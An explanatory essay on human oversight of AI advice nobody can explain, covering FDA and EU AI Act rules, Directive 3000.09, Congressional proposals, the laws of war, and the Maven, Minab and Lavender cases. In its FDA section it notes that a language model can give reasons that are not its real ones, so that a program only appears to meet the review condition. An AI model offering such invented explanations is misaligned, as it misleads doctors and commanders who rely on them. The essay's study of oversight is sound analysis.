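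A surgeon who removes an organ gets no second attempt, and a commander who marches an army away from its supplies may not get one either. The surgeon can draw on trials with earlier patients, but the commander has to rely on work done before the decision: firm limits on the worst results, simulations to find what would make the plan fail, and officers who have studied similar ideas in peacetime. Other AI systems can help by finding objections, but their agreement should count for little when an error they share would destroy the army.

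Sometimes the commander can make part of the decision reversible. Take again the choice between an ordinary plan with a 50 per cent chance of success and a strange one with an 80 per cent chance if it is sound and 10 per cent if it is flawed. If the strange plan is as likely to be sound as flawed, it succeeds 45 per cent of the time, so the ordinary one is better. Suppose the strange plan depends on the countryside having enough food, and a small force can go ahead for a few days to find out. The delay lowers the chance of success by five percentage points whichever plan follows. If the strange plan is sound, the army carries it out with a 75 per cent chance of success, and otherwise it returns to the ordinary plan with a 45 per cent chance. The average is 60 per cent, better than choosing either plan at once. The advantage disappears if the advance force warns the enemy, or if the army can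 discover the flaw only after it has left its supplies behind.

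## What the rules require, and what happened in war

No general rule in American, European or international law forbids a doctor or commander from acting on advice that nobody can explain. American medical law makes software that gives such advice harder to sell, and European law requires that people be able to oversee it. Military rules deal mainly with weapons and individual attacks, so they largely don't cover a program that proposes a campaign plan.

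### When medical software needs approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the law counts much medical software as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise doctors. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, a program escapes the FDA's review before sale only if it meets four conditions. Two other firms' summaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), give the wording, which amounts to this:

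- The program does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about a particular patient.

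A program that cannot show the basis of its advice fails the last condition. Its developer may still sell it as a device, but must usually first satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. This comes close to the view that hospitals should judge opaque programs by results, as they judge drugs. The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because the FDA allows most AI devices onto the market because they resemble a product already on sale, often without a randomised trial. A program that chose unusual sepsis doses would have no close equivalent and would probably face a stricter review.

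Explanations do not exempt a program that fails one of the other conditions. Software that finds blood clots on scans is a device because it processes images, even if it explains its findings clearly. The FDA has also treated urgent decisions as a poor fit for the exemption, since doctors making them have little time to review anything. This applies to the doctor with a septic patient, who must prescribe within minutes.

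The FDA gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a further version on 29 January. According to the National Law Review's summary, the program should give the doctor relevant information about the patient, including what is known and unknown, so that the doctor can apply their own judgement.

This would be useful for some programs. The AI Clinician once recommended a rare treatment because all six patients who had received it survived. A doctor who saw that there were only six would know the evidence was weak without following the rest of the calculation. With a neural network, there may be no such number to show. A language model can always produce reasons, but if they are not the real ones, the program only appears to meet the condition.

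*The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a comparison of the two versions by the consultancy Hardian Health, finds that the 2026 revision is also more explicit that programs giving a single recommendation can be offered without review. That is sensible where only one treatment is appropriate. But in sepsis, where several doses may be defensible, a single recommendation does not show the doctor the trade-offs.

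### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output in any particular case
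- stop it safely

A separate article obliges organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Whether a black box can satisfy Article 14 depends mostly on what it means to interpret an output correctly. A doctor can understand that a program estimates an 80 per cent chance of survival from a certain set of records, and that these records contain few patients like this one, without knowing why it recommends the dose. If that understanding is enough, unexplained advice is lawful when the doctor knows its limits. A stricter reading would require some grasp of the reasons, and the article does not settle which reading is correct. Article 14 also gives the doctor the power to overrule the machine, but that power is easier to guarantee than the ability to tell when to use it. In experiments, doctors have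 stopped many safe doses along with the dangerous ones.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that already need outside inspection, including most software that recommends treatments. Until then, European hospitals rely on the older law on medical devices, which requires evidence of safety and performance but has no equivalent of Article 14's list.

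The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so a European army's planning software has no Article 14 either.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not specify the level. According to *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a summary from the government software supplier Carahsoft, whoever authorises or operates these weapons must also do so with appropriate care and within the law of war, and the weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

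The directive's stated subject is autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. The exclusions GlobalSpec reproduces include cyberspace operations, unarmed drones and mines. Planning software needs no exclusion because it is not a weapon system.

The directive applies to a drone that finds and attacks its own target. If a program instead recommends the target, an officer approves it and a pilot fires the missile, the directive applies to any autonomous functions of the aircraft and missile but not to the program. The directive also does not apply to a program that advises a general to leave the supply line and march around the city, although this advice could put far more lives at risk than one drone. The Pentagon's general ethical principles for AI do cover such programs, but they do not impose the directive's specific requirements for testing and review.

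The 2023 version still appears to be in force in early December 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* calls it the latest update of a 2012 policy. The Pentagon can waive the policy's safeguards. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, last year's defence act requires it to tell Congress when it does, with the reasons and the expected duration. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and wants the definitions updated.

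### What Congress may add

The House of Representatives' version of the 2027 defence bill would close the planning gap by making the Pentagon extend the directive to AI that helps to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The magazine's account of the text names operational planning. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the new policy would have to include rules on approval, testing, human involvement, records that auditors can check, and rapid retesting.

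Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He pointed out that a human planning staff has many specialists who check one another, but it is hard to find out how an AI weighed the same considerations. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favours oversight, but he fears that controls will stay in place after the software has overcome the weaknesses that justified them, causing the forces to miss opportunities.

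The Senate's version concentrates on autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares this version with the senators' own bills that it draws on. Under the Senate's version, commanders and operators would need to be able to supervise or stop the use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the weapon's "operational context". An officer can understand the context of an attack without knowing why a program proposed it, so this wording would permit unexplained advice. The Senate text also requires training in questioning and overriding a system's output.

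Some of the senators' individual proposals bear more directly on unfamiliar strategies. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for extra review. Like Kempt and Nagel's second-opinion rule for diagnosis, this would probably block good unfamiliar plans along with bad ones, but it would give people more time to consider each plan. Elissa Slotkin's bill bans autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement, but allows a waiver in extraordinary circumstances if the system makes no more errors than trained people do. An error rate is a fair standard for recognising tanks but would be almost meaningless for campaign plans, because nobody learns how the rejected plans would have turned out. The Senate's defence bill keeps the ban and drops the waiver.

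Another bill, from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills of the people who use it. The study would provide some of the long-term evidence now missing from the argument that people lose judgement when they don't practise it.

Congress had not passed a final text by early December. Meanwhile, the president has directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI, as *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June.

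### Whether anyone could check the oversight

A rule that requires human judgement has little effect unless somebody can check whether people exercised it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, looked for such checks in the rules for buying military software. The Pentagon buys most custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway. Before development begins, a program office must produce documents that include a test strategy, a cybersecurity strategy and a plan for supporting the product.

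Lugo and Davis invented two programs, one with AI and one with conventional software, and followed both through this planning phase. At each point where the office had to write a document or make a decision, they recorded whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for what makes AI different, including its dependence on training data, its tendency to get worse as conditions change, and the need for human oversight. They list 20 documents that staff may have to consult. The main instruction for the pathway dates from October 2020, before today's language models.

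The rules worked well for building software in stages and for general cybersecurity, but they gave weak or no direction on training data, on tracing a model's behaviour, and on when to retrain it. Guidance on human oversight is in supplementary documents, not in the ones a program office must produce. Each office therefore has to interpret it for itself, and Lugo and Davis expect inconsistent results. They recommend a special route for AI within the pathway and changes to the required documents.

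An office buying a planning program could therefore complete its paperwork without stating how long an officer needs to examine a plan, or how many bad plans officers catch in that time. Lugo and Davis studied rules and an invented case, not real purchases, so some offices may do much better than the rules require. Their remedy is practical. The mandatory test strategy would have to report how many deliberately flawed recommendations officers rejected under realistic time pressure, so that an inspector could see whether the human check worked.

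### A commander's duties in an attack

The law of armed conflict applies whatever software a commander uses. Its main written rules are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Articles 48 and 51 contain the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, according to the legal journal JUSTICE. Other articles require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If attackers are unsure whether the enemy is using a school for military purposes, they must presume it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the duties of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding.

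None of these rules requires a commander to understand why a campaign plan would work, and a march round a city is not unlawful merely because it is odd. Attacks can be harder to justify without an explanation, because an ordinary building is a lawful target only if it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. An enemy barracks would need no explanation. But if a program recommends bombing a pumping station far from the front and nobody can say why, the commander cannot name the advantage, and so cannot show that the station is a military target or weigh the advantage against the harm to civilians who would lose their water.

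The rule on proportionality counts only a concrete and direct advantage. A machine's unexplained forecast that the chance of victory will rise from 60 to 70 per cent is hard to describe as either, so it is a weak answer to the question of what the advantage is. A commander may therefore be able to follow a campaign plan without understanding it as a whole, but needs a reason for attacking any target that is not obviously military.

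Courts judge commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time. A commander may reasonably rely on a well-tested program, but probably not after a warning that its data are old. Just Security stresses that people and states remain responsible for an attack, but that bad data, software faults and careless operators can combine to make it hard to establish who was at fault. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns that legal and moral responsibility may then fall on different people.

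A lawful attack can also be a mistake. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a British practice in which a legal adviser answers whether forces can lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser answers whether they should. A lawful strike may anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, or split an alliance. A planning program that leaves such effects out of its score could produce a plan that causes them and still passes every legal check.

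### Statements between governments

The international texts on military AI are political promises without enforcement, and most of them concern weapons or the final decision. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself but does not restrict one that advises a president to launch them, as language models did in Touchent's experiment.

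Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports the Chinese account, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Even if both leaders meant it, "involved" could describe a staff that studies a plan for a week or an officer who presses a button.

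The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. It affirms that international law applies to these systems throughout their development and use, but adds no new duty to understand their advice. The *Blueprint for Action* from the September 2024 summit in Seoul, one of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, is more relevant. It calls for personnel to be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI, expressly including decision-support systems. Its passage on nuclear weapons covers both the decision to use them and the actions that inform that decision.

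A strict reading of the Seoul text would bar an officer from acting on a plan that nobody could explain. But the text is not binding, and China did not endorse it. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

### Maven in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how fast such systems can work. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence from hundreds of sources and helps staff find possible targets and decide which to attack first. They had used it since at least 2019, when they used it in the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

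The published figures on its pace count different things:

| What the figure counts | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets selected by US forces | First 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 2,000 targets attacked with Maven's help | 96 hours | About 3 minutes |
| More than 13,000 US strikes | 38 days | About 4 minutes |
| 17,000 US and Israeli targets | 40 days | About 3½ minutes |

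The figure for 38 days comes from James Lacey's essay in Small Wars Journal. The others come from Just Security, which took the last one from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Airwars calls the pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict".

Because many people work at once, we cannot calculate from the intervals how long anyone spent on a target. If 50 teams had shared the first 1,000 targets round the clock, each team would have had 72 minutes per target, compared with about seven minutes if there had been five teams. Officers may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. Nobody has published the number of reviewers or the time they took, so we cannot judge from the strike totals whether the review was careful.

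It is also uncertain how much of the speed came from AI. Lacey writes that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Anthropic's Claude made it another ten times faster, which would be a 50-fold gain in all. Just Security reports a tenfold rise in how many targets the forces could process in a day. These figures may measure different stages of the work. American commanders have said that AI tools let them act faster, but Just Security cautions that this does not prove AI made the whole campaign's pace possible.

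Accounts also differ on which language model was used. Summers writes that Maven was running Claude. But in a sworn court statement in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to the attacks on the 2,000 targets. Both models may have been used. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which makes Claude, in February over the safeguards the company wanted in its contract, and had declared it a supply-chain risk.

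### The school in Minab

Early in the campaign, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. It killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, warnings that commanders ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

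Software's role in the strike is disputed. Just Security notes that officials have not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

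Palantir's statement and the press reports could all be accurate. If an old record marked the building as military, a program could process that record correctly and still put a school on the target list. A slower human staff would have started from the same record. The outcome would depend on whether somebody compared it with a recent photograph, and the reports suggest that somebody did raise the alarm. A clear label showing the date of the intelligence would have helped more than an explanation of how Maven ranks targets.

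Minab is evidence that the human check failed, but it does not show how far AI contributed to the failure. To settle that, the Pentagon would have to publish how old the intelligence was, what the screen showed, who received the warning and how long they had to act on it.

### Twenty seconds for a target

In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that marked individual men in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must verify each target independently.

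If the officers were right, one of them could approve 180 names in an hour, about 18 of them mistakes. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman on the list but not a man the system had misidentified. A person formally made every decision, but in most cases nothing that person did could have revealed the error. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), only some of the automated tools Israel has used in Gaza involve AI, so not all of them are learned systems.

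Congress heard these concerns on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) listed five witnesses for the hearing, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that supplies it. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

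### Fast lists and strange plans

Maven and Lavender found and ranked targets. No public account describes either producing a strategy that officers found strange. An officer looking at a missile launcher on Maven's list knows why an army would want to destroy it, and only has to check whether it is there. The two wars therefore give evidence about what happens to human approval when recommendations arrive quickly and in large numbers, but not about whether a machine's original plans are good or whether officers can recognise the good ones.

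A campaign plan arrives far less often than a target recommendation, so a staff may have days to examine it. In that respect, the prospects for human review are better than the record of Maven and Lavender suggests. But a plan also determines which targets matter. Under a familiar plan, an officer with seven minutes can ask whether destroying a bridge will delay the enemy's reserves. If nobody understands the plan, the officer cannot answer that question even with seventy minutes, and the law still requires the attack to offer a definite military advantage.

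Summers argues that Western forces cannot keep their present oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, starting with an agreement among allies on which judgements humans must make. For unfamiliar plans, one such judgement could be what purpose each target that is not plainly military serves. The staff would write down these purposes while reviewing the plan and remove any target for which they could find none. This would slow the preparation of a campaign but not the fighting, and the army might have to give up an attack that only the machine understood.
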